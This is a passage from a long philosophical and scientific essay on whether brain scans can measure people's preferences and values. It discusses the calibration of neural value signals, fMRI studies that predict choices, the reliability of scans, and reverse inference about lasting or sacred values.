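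Guala (2019), in *Preferences*, objects to the view that anything that functions as a preference counts as mental, because it makes the claim that preferences are mental too easy to establish. Economists who want more psychology in economics are asking their colleagues to study how people actually decide, and redefining "mental" doesn't meet that request. Guala prefers to define a preference as a disposition to choose in certain ways given certain beliefs, and to allow that this disposition can have different causes.

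In one of Guala's examples, Tony was once ill after eating pepperoni pizza. The next time someone offers it, his stomach turns and he refuses. The time after that, he feels nothing but remembers the illness and decides against it. By the third time, refusing has become a habit. Guala says that Tony has the same preference throughout, although the cause of his refusal changes. The causes of a preference need not even be psychological. Three members of a hiring committee might each rank the candidates consistently, while majority votes between pairs lead the committee to prefer Smith to Jones, Jones to Brown and Brown to Smith. A scan of every member's brain would not explain this without the voting rule.

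If Guala is right, neuroscientists shouldn't expect one brain signal for all preferences, or even for all of Tony's refusals. He acknowledges that knowing the cause can still improve predictions. His account suits economists who want to predict demand for pizza, but it deliberately ignores differences that matter for values. Habit and concern for health could each give the walker the same preference for going out after lunch, and we want to know which one does.

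In 2016, the philosopher Christopher Clarke defended a view closer to Gul and Pesendorfer's. He argued that economists can legitimately treat statements about preferences as shorthand for descriptions of choices, without accepting the cruder positivist doctrines that often accompany this view. That would weaken Dietrich and List's argument, because economists who use "preference" this way are not committed to the existence of a mental state. It wouldn't make brain evidence irrelevant to values, since on both the surface and the layer account, "she values her health" is not shorthand for a list of her choices.

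### Whether brains can value things

In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), the neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker object instead to the language used about brains. They argue that words such as "believe" and "decide" apply to people and other whole animals, and make no sense when applied to brains. They call this mistake the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. By the same reasoning, the walker may value her health, but her vmPFC can't value anything. She shows what she values through what she does, says and feels, and a brain region has no behaviour of its own that could show this.

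The philosophers Daniel Dennett and John Searle have replied to Bennett and Hacker. Dennett thinks scientists can usefully apply psychological words to parts of the brain in a weaker sense. Searle thinks Bennett and Hacker confuse the behaviour by which we recognise a mental state with the state itself.

The argument that only a person, and never a brain region, can value something has a limited effect on whether brain activity can be evidence of what someone values, even if it is correct. Activity in the vmPFC could be evidence that a woman values her health, just as a high thermometer reading is evidence that a child has an infection although the thermometer isn't ill. The argument does give behaviour a kind of priority, because we learn what "valuing" means partly from how people act, whereas researchers have to discover which brain signals go with it.

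### Calibrating a brain signal

This priority leads to the calibration objection. If a brain signal counts as a measure of value only because researchers matched it to behaviour, it seems the signal could never show that the behaviour was misleading.

*From desire to subjective value* (Hartner, 2014) describes experiments on monkeys by Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad that show how the matching works. The monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices. If a monkey was indifferent between one unit of juice A and four units of juice B, the researchers counted a unit of A as worth four units of B. They recorded 931 cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, and looked for cells whose activity followed these values. Some fired in line with the value of a juice on offer, and others with the value of the juice the monkey chose.

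If one of these cells had stopped following the monkey's choices, the researchers would probably have concluded that it didn't encode value. That conclusion is almost unavoidable given the definition Hartner takes from the field, which says that subjective values are the average firing rates of certain neurons that predict choice, allowing for some randomness. Under this definition, a signal that stopped predicting choice would no longer be subjective value.

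Calibrating a brain signal against choices doesn't determine all of its properties. In recordings from 557 cells, the response to a juice stayed largely the same whichever other juice was available. Calibration didn't guarantee this, so the researchers learned something new from the recordings.

A common reply to the objection compares the signal to a thermometer. People could at first check thermometers against touch in clear cases, such as snow and hot water, but now we let thermometers correct touch. If you keep one hand in cold water and the other in hot water, then put both in lukewarm water, it feels warm to the first hand and cool to the second. You would trust a thermometer over your hands because your hands disagree with each other, different kinds of thermometer agree, and we know why the hands go wrong.

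Before a brain signal could correct our judgment about a value in this way, researchers would need to test it on clear cases, where many kinds of evidence agree about what people value. The signal would have to track the value in those cases, not something that accompanies it. For example, people who value their partnerships may also be happier, so a signal that distinguishes them from people who don't might be tracking happiness. Researchers could check this by including unhappy people who plainly care about their partners and happy people who plainly don't.

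The signal must also mean the same thing in the unclear case. In a study Camerer describes, Ming Hsu and colleagues tested something similar. They estimated from people's choices how strongly each person disliked unknown odds, and found that those who disliked them less had less activity in the right orbitofrontal cortex. Extending this trend to people with no activity there gave a predicted score of 0.85. Patients with damage in that area later made choices that gave a score of 0.82. The calibration seems to have held outside the range where the researchers made it, though two close numbers are weak evidence without their margins of error. The researchers also still needed the patients' choices to confirm the prediction.

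Barak's depression could change what a brain signal means. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a signal appears in 90% of people who clearly value their partnerships and 10% of people who clearly don't, and that the other evidence about Barak leaves the odds even. If depression doesn't affect the signal, the probability that he still values the partnership would be 90% if the signal is found and 10% if it isn't. But if depression halves both rates, to 45% and 5%, finding the signal would still give 90%, while not finding it would give about 37% (odds of 0.55 to 0.95). A researcher who didn't find the signal and relied on the original rates would be much too confident that Barak had stopped valuing the partnership.

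To learn the correct rates, researchers would need depressed people whose values they already knew. They could follow patients until they recovered and see who returned to their old commitments, but some of those patients might have lost the value while ill and then regained it. The thermometer reply is therefore more convincing for people who are healthy but hard to observe than for people whose illness is the reason for doubt. If the aim is to show that someone's choices don't reflect her values, the reply fails for subjective value as Hartner defines it, because a measure of subjective value would count as correct only when it agreed with her choices.

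### Subjective value and desire

Hartner asks whether subjective value is what philosophers mean by desire. Many philosophers accept the Humean theory of motivation, according to which a belief about what is right can't move someone to act unless she also has a desire. If neuroscientists have found desires in the brain, their results might help settle whether this theory is true.

Hartner thinks the ordinary idea of desire matches neither subjective value nor utility. In the neuroscientists' model, every option has some subjective value, including the ones a person rejects. If desire is subjective value, then a desire is always present when someone acts, as the Humean theory says, but one is also present for everything she decides against, so the theory would be true but explain very little. If desire is instead utility, the quantity in economists' models of rational choice, then a person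 would always have to choose what she most desired, because economists work out utilities from choices. People don't always do this, and they also break the rules of those models in predictable ways. Philosophers could add exceptions to the ordinary idea of desire until it fitted the data, but Hartner thinks it would then no longer be the ordinary idea.

The first part of this argument seems to overlook a Humean reply. A Humean can say that the strengths of competing desires explain what a person does, much as the weights on a balance explain which side goes down even though there are weights on both. Hartner is right that we should show that the two concepts fit rather than assume it. He concludes only that the sciences may have to develop their own concepts of motivation instead of adding detail to the philosophers' concepts, and he doesn't claim that desires are unreal.

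Subjective value is even further from valuing than from desire. If Watson's squash player gave in and smashed his opponent in the face, the subjective value of doing so would, by definition, probably have been higher than that of walking away, even though he sees nothing good in it. A measure designed to reflect choices will also reflect those he makes against his values, so neuroscientists would need some other signal to tell whether a choice fits his values or conflicts with them.

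### Brain evidence about constraints

A brain finding can also bear on a person's values without measuring them. In a 2018 commentary on Doris's book in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, Niemi and Graham raise the problem of telling values from constraints. They compare Doris's account with findings from psychology and neuroscience about how people assign responsibility and blame, and how they understand themselves after trauma. Their sources include studies in which brain damage or an anti-anxiety drug changed people's moral judgments.

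Findings like these can help identify a constraint, but they don't identify anyone's values, since they concern how people judge. If someone judges others more harshly only while she is taking a drug, the harshness is poor evidence of what she values. An observer can apply Doris's own marks of a value, such as whether a person would accept a substitute, without a scan, but still has to know whether the person was able to act differently.

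Suppose that a man who cares about his partner has a 20% chance of being silent through dinner, and an indifferent man has an 80% chance. Barak's silence would then move the odds from even to 4 to 1 in favour of indifference. But suppose a scan finds damage that leaves 90% of people silent at dinner, whether they care or not. His silence would then be no evidence of indifference, and the odds would return to even. The scan would remove Abby's reason to conclude that Barak is indifferent, though it wouldn't show that he cares about her. The calibration objection doesn't apply, because doctors can check the effects of the damage against patients' ability to speak without first deciding what any of them value.

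## Predicting choices from brain scans

After calibrating a brain signal against some of a person's choices, researchers can test whether it predicts others. In a demanding version of this test, Smith, Bernheim and colleagues (2013), in *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices*, tested whether brain activity recorded while people merely look at things predicts what they will choose later. Such a method could help economists when real choices are hard to observe, for example when estimating how much people would pay to protect a coastline. In surveys, people tend to overstate such amounts and to favour whatever seems virtuous.

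### Choices between snacks

Researchers told 35 people not to eat for four hours before the experiment. In an fMRI scanner, each person saw pictures of 100 snack foods, three times each. They knew they would have to eat at least three spoonfuls of one of the foods at the end, but not that they would choose between them. After the scan, they chose between pairs of the foods, then rated how much they liked each food on a scale from −3 to 3. Eight people moved their heads too much to produce usable scans, which left 27.

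The first ten of these people chose from 200 pairs, and the same foods appeared in several pairs. A model using their scans predicted well over 80% of the choices, which the researchers thought was too good to be true. They realised that the model could succeed without detecting value. If a woman chooses crisps over nuts and nuts over raisins, she will probably choose crisps over raisins. A model could predict this just by identifying each food from some chance quirk in her brain activity. For the other 17 people, each food therefore appeared in only one pair, so every prediction was about two foods the model had not used before.

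The scans covered about 45,000 small cubes of grey matter, called voxels. For each pair of foods, let $D$ be the list of differences between a person's responses to the two foods, one difference per voxel. The model gives the probability $p$ that she will choose the first food:

$$p=\frac{e^{\gamma_0+\gamma\cdot D}}{1+e^{\gamma_0+\gamma\cdot D}}$$

The weights $\gamma$ determine how much each voxel counts. With so many weights and so few choices to learn from, it is easy to find weights that fit the known choices perfectly and predict new ones badly. The researchers reduced this problem with a method called LASSO, which chooses the weights that maximise

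$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[y_t\log p_t+(1-y_t)\log(1-p_t)\right]-\lambda\sum_v|\gamma_v|.$$

Here $T$ is the number of choices, and $y_t$ is 1 if the person chose the first food on occasion $t$ and 0 if she didn't. The first part measures how well the model fits. The second part subtracts a penalty for large weights, which pushes most of them to exactly zero and leaves about 21 voxels in use on average. The researchers fitted the model to 48 of a person's 50 choices, predicted the other two, and repeated this until they had predicted every choice. They also used a group's average brain responses to predict whether its average rating of a food would be above or below the median.

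| Prediction | Accuracy (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|
| One person's choice between two new foods | 61.3% |
| A group's average rating of a new food | 73% |
| The same, for people whose data the model had not used | 60.3% |

Accuracy for individuals ranged from 44% to 76%. The model did significantly better than chance for nine of the 17 people, averaging 68.2% accuracy for them and 53.5% for the other eight. Chance alone would produce about one significant result among 17 people, so the nine are probably not a fluke. But the 68.2% average is biased upward, because the researchers picked out these nine people by how well the model had worked for them. They looked for other differences between the two groups, such as attentiveness, strength of preference and head movement, and found none that mattered. Anyone using the method on a new person would have to check it against some of that person's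 choices before relying on it.

The model was also overconfident. On average, it gave the food it predicted a 72.7% chance of being chosen, but people chose that food only 61.3% of the time. For the nine people the model worked for, its probabilities were still informative. When those probabilities averaged 92.7%, these people chose the predicted food 84.4% of the time. For the other eight, the probabilities had no detectable relation to what they chose.

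Asking people what they liked worked much better. They chose the food they rated higher 85% of the time in one version of the choice task and 90% of the time in the other. But people gave their ratings after choosing and may have made them match their choices, which would exaggerate the ratings' advantage over the scans. Smith and colleagues didn't test how much a scan would add to what people report, but we can make a rough estimate by assuming that the ratings are right 85% of the time and the scan is right 61.3% of the time whatever the ratings are. The odds that a person will choose the higher-rated food are about 5.7 to 1 before the scan, which either multiplies or divides them by about 1.6. That gives a probability of 90% if the scan agrees with her rating and 78% if it doesn't. An observer should predict the higher-rated food in both cases, so the scan would change only how confident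 he is.

A scan would be more useful when a person rates two foods equally or has a reason to lie about her ratings. But foods she likes equally are likely to produce similar brain responses.

### Weak signals and noisy measurements

Two years earlier, Levy, Lazzaro and colleagues (2011), in *Choice from Non-Choice*, had reported a similar experiment with 12 people. While in the scanner, the participants decided whether to play lotteries, which let the researchers locate the areas that responded to value in each person's brain. They searched the medial prefrontal cortex, which includes the vmPFC, and the striatum, a deep brain structure important for learning from rewards. They then recorded activity in the areas they found as the participants looked at 20 items, such as DVDs and stationery. Afterwards, the participants chose between every pair of items, twice.

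The researchers predicted that people would choose whichever item had produced more brain activity. These predictions were right for 56% of all choices and 83% of choices between the items ranked furthest apart. People changed their minds on only 9.3% of pairs when they chose a second time, so predicting without the scans that everyone would repeat their first choice would have been right about 91% of the time.

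Levy's participants also had to decide every few pictures whether to buy the item, so they may have been considering whether to buy even when they were only looking. That would have made their choices easier to predict from the scans, an advantage that Smith and colleagues' design did not have.

Webb, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Random Utility*, reanalysed these data to find out why the predictions were so weak. They distinguished randomness in a person's choices from errors in measuring her brain activity. Everyone faced each pair twice, and comparing the two choices gives a clue about which is larger. Suppose a scan ranks a DVD far above a notebook. If the person picks each once, she may like them about equally. If she picks the notebook both times, the scan probably mismeasured her response, which made both predictions wrong.

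The researchers estimated that the measurement error had a standard deviation about 4.7 times that of the randomness in people's choices. Variance is the square of standard deviation, so measurement error made up roughly 96% of the combined variance. This figure is approximate because the statistical model simplifies how errors for different pairs are related. When the researchers allowed for measurement error, the estimated link between brain activity and choice became about five times as strong. They found no such link in a control region in the occipital cortex, at the back of the brain.

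So these brain areas may carry much more information about choice than a scanner can currently extract. Webb and colleagues also found that the scans predicted choices barely as well as the items' prices and quality ratings did. Using all of them together improved the predictions, which is some evidence that a scan can add to other information. But the researchers tested the model on the same choices they had used to fit it, and extra variables usually look more useful in that kind of test than they do with new choices.

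### What the signals represent

Even a signal that predicts choice might not represent how much an option is worth to the person. In 2013 Oscar Bartra, Joseph McGuire and Joseph Kable combined the results of 206 fMRI studies to see where brain activity varied with subjective value. In the vmPFC and the ventral (lower) striatum, activity mostly rose with value. This was true both when people were deciding and when they received something, and for both money and basic rewards such as food.

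In other regions, such as the anterior insula, some studies found more activity for better options and others found more for worse ones. Bartra and colleagues suggested that these regions respond to anything important or arousing, whether good or bad. If the walker's insula became active when she opened the results of a blood test, she might be delighted or alarmed. Bartra and colleagues pooled the locations that studies had reported, so their results show where researchers agree there is a value-related signal, but not how accurately that signal would predict one person's choices.

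Prediction methods can use brain responses to value itself or responses that tend to vary with it, such as attention. Smith and colleagues got better results from the whole brain than from the ventral striatum and vmPFC alone. They say this is because fMRI signals from those two areas are noisy, and because activity elsewhere in the brain related to attention and arousal also tends to vary with value. In Van der Laan, De Ridder and colleagues' *Appearance Matters* (2012), where people chose between food packages, brain activity predicted choices with up to 61.2% accuracy. One of the two regions that gave this result is known for its role in vision. The difference between attention and value may not matter to a company that wants to know which package will sell, but it matters for inferring what a person cares about, because people also pay attention to things they dislike.

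Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv raised a more basic doubt in 2021. They argue that the brain doesn't normally choose by putting all options on a common scale of value and comparing them, as neuroscientists often assume. An animal could instead learn directly what to do in each situation. If going left has usually led to juice, the tendency to go left gets stronger, and the animal never needs a number for how much the juice is worth. People can also choose by rules of thumb, such as always ordering what they had last time.

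Researchers would still find brain activity that correlated with value in such an animal. Because they calculate value from the animal's choices, a cell that reflected its tendency to choose an option would look like one that reflected the option's value. So could a cell that reflected attention or preparation to move. On this view, the predictions in the snack experiment could be genuine even if no part of anyone's brain represented how much a snack was worth.

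The best evidence against Hayden and Niv's view comes from experiments that alter brain activity directly. In a 2020 study, Sébastien Ballesta, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and colleagues applied electric currents to monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex, where Padoa-Schioppa and Assad had found cells whose activity followed value. The monkeys were choosing between juices at the time. A strong current made their choices more erratic, while a weak one shifted their choices in a direction the researchers could predict.

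The prediction relied on how these cells adjust to the range of values on offer. Suppose that offers of juice A vary between 0 and 10 units of value, and offers of juice B between 0 and 5. If the cells for each juice use their full range of firing to cover its offers, then a current that raises firing by a tenth of that range adds 1 unit to the value of A but only 0.5 to the value of B. The current should therefore make the monkey choose A more often, or B if the ranges are swapped. As expected, the monkeys' choices shifted towards the juice with the wider range.

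This is good evidence that activity in the region affects choice rather than merely resulting from it. It also fits value coding better than an effect on movement, which would not obviously depend on the range of offers. But Hayden and Niv's claim is about what brains do by default, and it could still be true despite this result. A monkey that has spent months trading off amounts of two juices might learn to use a common scale that it wouldn't use elsewhere. Even if the scale is general, the experiment concerns only the value of a drink at the moment of choice.

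### Forecasting what a crowd will choose

Group predictions were the most accurate in the snack experiment, and some researchers now scan small groups of people to forecast what a much larger public will do. In a study published in 2025, Alexander Genevsky and colleagues scanned groups of about 40 people and compared them with thousands of people online. Neuroscience News' *Brain Activity Can Predict Crowd Behavior* describes two of the experiments, in which people decided whether to fund real Kickstarter film projects or whether to keep watching short YouTube videos.

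The choices of the people in the scanner didn't always match those of the people online. Activity in the scanned group's nucleus accumbens, a part of the ventral striatum, predicted the online choices more dependably than the scanned group's own choices did. It forecast the online choices even when the two groups had different make-ups, while forecasts from the scanned group's choices depended on how representative that group was.

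Genevsky and colleagues explain the result by the order in which the brain responds. An early feeling that something is good or bad, which they associate with the nucleus accumbens, seems to be similar across people. Later processing in other regions varies more between people, and the final choice reflects both. A sample's choices therefore reflect many individual quirks that don't carry over to the wider public, while the early signal reflects fewer.

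If this explanation is right, the signal is useful for forecasting a crowd partly because it leaves out much of what distinguishes one person from another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of the variation in one person's responses to different film projects reflects a reaction that everyone shares, and the other 90% is individual taste and noise. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average response of 40 people has a reliability of

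$$\frac{40\times0.1}{1+39\times0.1}\approx0.82.$$

The average is therefore a good measure of the shared reaction. But any one person's responses correlate with the shared reaction at only about 0.32 (the square root of 0.1). A forecaster could correctly predict which films the public will fund and still know very little about whether a particular person will fund one of them.

The forecast also ranks films rather than people. If it correctly implies that 30% of the public will back a documentary about a river, it still doesn't identify the backers or distinguish someone who loves rivers from someone whose cousin directed the film. To attribute a value to one backer, an observer would need evidence that varied with that person's reasons.

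### Combining choices with reward signals

Choices alone often fail to separate what a person believes from what she values. To help with this, *Neurally Revealed Preference and Beliefs over Resolving Uncertainty*, by Bucher, Yan and colleagues, proposes extending revealed preference from choices to a brain signal called the reward prediction error. This is the reward a person gets minus the reward she expected. Earlier studies found that fMRI signals in the ventral striatum follow it.

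The walker's decision to give up lunch with her colleagues shows how this could work. The walk has an expected value of 9 under both explanations of her choice, but the explanations imply different reactions to getting the benefit.

| What she thinks beforehand | Error if the benefit comes | Error if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of a benefit worth 10 | 10 − 9 = 1 | 0 − 9 = −9 |
| 30% chance of a benefit worth 30 | 30 − 9 = 21 | 0 − 9 = −9 |

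A large positive error alone would be ambiguous, because she might have valued the benefit highly or just not expected it. Together with her choice, it could show which. Scanners don't measure brain activity in units of value, but the observer could still work out how likely she thought the benefit was by comparing her responses to good and bad outcomes. If $p$ is the probability she gives to a benefit worth $v$, the error is $(1-p)v$ if she gets the benefit and $-pv$ if she doesn't. The ratio of their sizes is $(1-p)/p$, which doesn't depend on $v$ or on the scanner's units. A ratio of 1 to 9 gives $p=0.9$, and a ratio of 21 to 9 gives $p=0.3$.

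This calculation assumes that the signal rises as much after a good surprise as it falls after an equally bad one, and that nothing else affects it. In 2010, Robb Rutledge and colleagues tested a less demanding version of the theory. They worked out conditions that any reward prediction error signal must satisfy. For example, two fully expected prizes should produce the same response even if one is much better. Activity in the nucleus accumbens satisfied these conditions, but activity in the anterior insula did not.

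Bucher and colleagues designed an experiment in which people could win $50 or $25, or nothing, on a wheel of fortune. The wheel's make-up came into view gradually, so people could update their estimated chance of winning. At a random moment, the researchers asked what chance of winning $50 would be as attractive as the current gamble. In a pilot study with 55 people and no scanner, the answers closely followed the real odds when both gambles had the same prize, though people were slightly pessimistic when part of the wheel was hidden. When the prizes differed, the answers also showed how much each person disliked risk.

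Scanning was still under way when the team presented this work in 2022, so the pilot shows only that the behavioural half of the method works. The scans are meant to test whether the beliefs and preferences inferred from the ventral striatum agree with those inferred from behaviour. If they do, the method could be used to track how beliefs change between choices. It still couldn't show whether the walker wanted the benefit for herself or for her partner, because we can't tell from the size of a reward why it is rewarding.

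### How repeatable scans are

Comparing one person's brain activity with another's requires a measure that gives similar results on different days. In 2020, Maxwell Elliott and colleagues combined 90 experiments in which 1,008 people had done a task in a scanner more than once. The average reliability was 0.397. At that level, only about 63% of the people who scored in the top half on the first scan would do so again on the second, compared with 50% by chance. They also analysed 11 common tasks in two newer datasets and found reliabilities between 0.067 and 0.485 in the brain regions of interest.

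Philip Kragel and colleagues replied in 2021 that reliability depends on what researchers measure. Elliott's team had looked mainly at average activity in single regions, using tasks that psychologists had often designed to produce the same effect in everyone. Kragel and colleagues pointed to measures that combine activity across many parts of the brain, some of which are highly reliable. Their reply doesn't resolve the problem for studies that rely on one region, and later evidence about those was worse. In 2022 James Kennedy and colleagues reported on three tasks in a large American study of children, including one about winning and losing money. Average reliability in the regions that the tasks usually activate was below 0.1, both within a session and across two years, though it was higher among children who kept still.

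These figures don't directly undermine the snack experiment. Smith and colleagues compared one person's responses to different foods, whereas Elliott and colleagues asked whether differences between people would persist. Everyone's readings could change from week to week, and researchers could still use each week's scan to rank one woman's snacks correctly. The low reliabilities matter more for claims that compare people, such as the claim that the walker's brain responds more strongly to health than most people's do, because her rank might change if researchers scanned her again.

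The results of a scan also depend on how researchers analyse it. In 2020, Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave 70 teams the same data from 108 people who had decided whether to accept gambles with an even chance of winning one sum or losing another. Each team tested the same nine hypotheses about value-related activity, and no two teams analysed the data in the same way. On average, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority about whether a hypothesis was supported, out of a possible maximum of 50%. For five of the hypotheses, between 21% and 37% of teams reported a significant effect. One of these five was that activity in the vmPFC would rise with the amount a person could win, which is close to a textbook claim about that region.

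The underlying maps of brain activity were more alike than these conclusions suggest, because many teams found similar patterns but set different thresholds for significance. Paul Taylor and colleagues reanalysed the teams' results in 2023 and argued that researchers should also show effects below the threshold, since hiding them makes studies seem to conflict more than they do. This would help readers compare studies, but a doctor or a court with one person's scan would still have to decide whether it counts as positive.

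Researchers who want to predict choices can decide between methods of analysis by seeing which one best predicts choices they have held back. Smith and colleagues set the size of the LASSO penalty this way. Researchers who wanted to detect whether someone values her health would have no such simple check.

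## Brain scans of lasting values

The people in the snack experiment had gone four hours without food, so their brain responses partly reflected hunger. The same picture of crisps would probably have produced a weaker response after a large lunch, whereas a value someone has held for years shouldn't depend on when they last ate.

Brosch and Sander describe this as the difference between economic value, their name for subjective value, and core values. Core values are stable beliefs about what is desirable, which guide a person's choices in many situations and form part of how she sees herself. Economic value can explain why she bought crisps today, while core values are supposed to explain why her choices stay similar over the years and differ from her neighbour's.

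In 2012, Brosch, Sander and their colleagues compared the two kinds of value in 18 people. In the scanner, participants rated how important it was to them to do things like correct an injustice, and how much they liked activities such as playing tennis. Rating liking produced activity in the vmPFC and other regions that usually track economic value. Rating importance produced more activity elsewhere in the medial prefrontal cortex and in the dorsal (upper) striatum. The two kinds of value may depend on different brain systems, but the difference could also arise because correcting an injustice is a more abstract idea than playing tennis. Brosch and Sander wanted to see the prefrontal result replicated.

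They propose that core values affect choices partly by changing how rewarding each option seems. Suppose lunch with her colleagues is worth 8 to the walker. The walk would be worth 6 for the fresh air alone, and her concern for health adds 3, so she walks. A brain signal that followed economic value would reflect the total of 9. It would be the same if she cared nothing for her health but loved the river enough to add 3. To isolate the contribution of her concern for health, researchers would have to change what she believed about the walk's effect on her health and measure how far the signal fell.

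The influence might also run the other way. Someone whose brain responds strongly to money may make selfish choices so often that she comes to think of self-interest as one of her principles. A correlation between a brain response and a core value would be consistent with either explanation.

### Keeping money or giving it away

The most direct evidence for the proposal comes from an experiment that Brosch, Coppin and colleagues reported in *Generating value(s)* (2010). Each of 19 people chose a charity and then accepted or refused 100 offers in the scanner. Some offers gave the participant a point, worth 0.6 Swiss francs, at nobody's expense. Others took a point from the participant and gave the charity two. Afterwards, the participants rated how important each of 58 values was as a guiding principle in their lives, and these ratings gave each participant a score for self-interest.

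People with higher scores accepted fewer of the costly donations, with a correlation of −0.51. With 19 people, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about −0.07 and −0.78. Those with higher scores also had stronger responses in the ventral striatum when they gained money for themselves, as we would expect if valuing self-interest makes money more rewarding. But someone who is behind on her rent might also respond strongly to money, keep more of it, and rate wealth more highly that year.

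The results for giving are harder to interpret. Striatal activity was lower in people who gave more, whereas Jorge Moll's and William Harbaugh's teams had earlier found that it rose when people gave. Brosch and Sander suggest that the designs explain the difference. In Harbaugh's experiment, for example, the amount the charity received didn't depend on how much the donor lost, so the analysis could separate pleasure at the charity's gain from the pain of paying for it. Low striatal activity while someone gives money away therefore doesn't show that she doesn't care about the cause. The most generous participants in the Swiss experiment had more activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, an area that people use when they think about what others need.

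Brosch and colleagues related the scans to the questionnaire and, separately, to the donations. They didn't test whether adding a scan to someone's questionnaire answers would improve a prediction of her donations.

### Thinking about a value and holding it

The questionnaire in that experiment covers the same ten values that Bardi and Schwartz compared with behaviour. Schwartz arranges them in a circle where neighbouring values serve similar motives and opposite values conflict. For example, universalism and benevolence lie opposite power and achievement.

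In *Neural coding of human values is underpinned by brain areas*, Leszkowicz, Maio and colleagues (2021) tested whether the brain treats these groups differently. They scanned 23 people while they considered 50 values, such as honesty, wealth and world peace. Each value appeared for five seconds. Participants had to think about it for three seconds before rating its importance from 1 to 5, so that the researchers could separate thinking from pressing a button. One person's data were unusable because of technical problems.

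People showed more activity in the dorsomedial and ventromedial prefrontal cortex when they considered values that concern others than when they considered values that concern oneself. Part of the difference arose because activity fell below its resting level when they considered self-concerned values such as wealth and power. The researchers found no difference between values that favour change and values that favour tradition, and none of the ten values stood out from the rest.

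These results show that thinking about honesty differs from thinking about wealth, but everyone in the scanner thought about both. Even a ruthless man has to think about other people when he reads the words "protection of the weak". To learn what he values, we would need a signal that varied with how much each item mattered to him. Leszkowicz and colleagues looked for one by adding each person's ratings to the analysis, and found no region where activity during the three seconds of thought varied with those ratings. In the 2012 experiment, importance ratings did correlate with activity in the precuneus and the anterior prefrontal cortex. Both samples were small, so neither result is strong evidence.

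An earlier experiment tested Schwartz's circle through choices. In *Neural evidence of motivational conflict between social values*, Leszkowicz, Linden and colleagues had 23 people pick the more important of two values. When the two served similar motives, like wealth and success, people took longer and had more activity in regions associated with conflict than when the two were opposed, like curiosity and stability. The researchers hoped brain data would reveal mental processes without relying on what people say or do, but here the response times had already shown which choices were hard.

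### Values that people refuse to sell

A scan would be more useful if it could distinguish between two explanations of the same behaviour. A woman who refuses to renounce her belief in God for $100 might be following a rule that she doesn't weigh against anything, or she might put a price above $100 on her belief. Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012), in *The price of your soul*, used fMRI to try to tell these explanations apart.

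The study had 43 participants, 32 of whom had brain scans. Participants first read 124 statements one at a time, such as "You are a Pepsi drinker" and "You are willing to kill an innocent human being", without having to decide anything. The statements formed 62 pairs of opposites, and participants next chose the one in each pair that was true of them. After the scan, they learned that they could sell these answers. For each answer, they could name a price from $1 to $100 or refuse to sell. They then rolled dice to get a number up to 100. If the number was higher than their price, they received that many dollars and the answer switched to its opposite. At the end, they had to sign a list of all their answers, including the reversed ones.

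The researchers classed an answer as sacred if the person refused to name a price for it. On average, people offered 59% of their answers for sale, though one person offered only 8% and others offered all of them. When 28 of the participants answered again 6 to 14 months later, 96.4% of their sacred answers had not changed, and these were more stable than the answers they had been willing to sell.

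Berns and colleagues found that statements people later refused to sell produced more activity in the left temporoparietal junction, towards the back of the brain, and in the left ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, low on the side of the frontal lobe. Earlier studies had linked the first region to moral judgment and the second to recalling rules. There was no significant difference in regions that track worth, such as the vmPFC and striatum, where activity should be especially strong if a sacred value is just something with a very high price. The researchers concluded that people treat sacred values as rules about right and wrong, without calculating costs and benefits.

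People in the behavioural part of this experiment had little at stake whether they sold an answer or refused, and this affects the conclusion. They received the average of what they earned over all 62 answers, so selling one for the full $100 would have added only about $1.61 to their pay. The signature didn't commit them to anything either, so someone who sold her belief in God for $40 may have gone to church the following Sunday as usual. For every pair of statements, more people sold their answer than had said they would change the corresponding behaviour for money.

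### From a brain region back to a value

The conclusion about rules also depends on reverse inference, which means reasoning from activity in a brain region to the mental state that supposedly produced it. In 2006 the psychologist Russell Poldrack pointed out that the strength of such an inference depends on how often the region is active when the mental state is absent. Suppose a region is active in 80% of people who hold a value and in 40% of people who don't. If the odds that someone holds it are even before the scan, then by Bayes' rule the odds after finding activity are

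$$\frac{1}{1}\times\frac{0.8}{0.4}=\frac{2}{1},$$

or a probability of 67%. If the region is inactive, the odds fall to 0.2 to 0.6, or 25%. For a rarer value, which only one person in ten holds, finding activity would raise the probability from 10% to just 18%. A researcher who knew only the first figure, 80%, might be tempted to treat the activity as near proof.

Poldrack worked out an example using a database of published scans. Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, is known for its role in language. It was active in about 19% of the comparisons that involved language and about 8% of those that didn't. If there is a 50% chance that someone is using language, activity there raises it to only 69%. Florian Hutzler replied in 2014 that the inference can be much stronger when researchers know which task the person was doing, because that rules out many other explanations of the activity. His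 correction is reasonable, but researchers still have to measure both rates in that task.

Berns and colleagues partly did so for the temporoparietal junction. In the follow-up survey, participants said whether they had made each choice by considering right and wrong, costs and benefits, or neither. The researchers used these answers to find regions that were more active for choices about right and wrong, then checked those regions in the scans from the first reading. This is better than relying on other people's experiments, but the researchers used the same statements for both steps, and participants gave "right and wrong" as their reason for 73% of sacred answers and 28% of the others. The region might therefore respond to anything that distinguishes statements about killing from statements about Pepsi, such as how serious the subject is or whether it involves other people. The researchers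 checked that the statements' length, grammar, legal content and richness in meaning didn't explain the result, but these checks don't cover seriousness.

Learning from the survey that someone gave "right and wrong" as her reason multiplies the odds that an answer was sacred by 73.2/27.8, or about 2.6. Activity in the imaginary brain region, with rates of 80% and 40%, would multiply those odds by 2, so one question asked online months later was slightly more informative than the region.

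### Reflecting on values and later exercise

Emily Falk's research group compared brain scans of inactive adults with how much they moved outside the laboratory. The adults wore accelerometers, which record movement, before the scan and for the following month. Some reflected on a value they had ranked as most important, such as friends and family or independence, while a control group reflected on one that mattered little to them. Everyone then saw messages about the dangers of sitting too much. People often react defensively to such messages, and psychologists think reflecting on an important value makes them less defensive.

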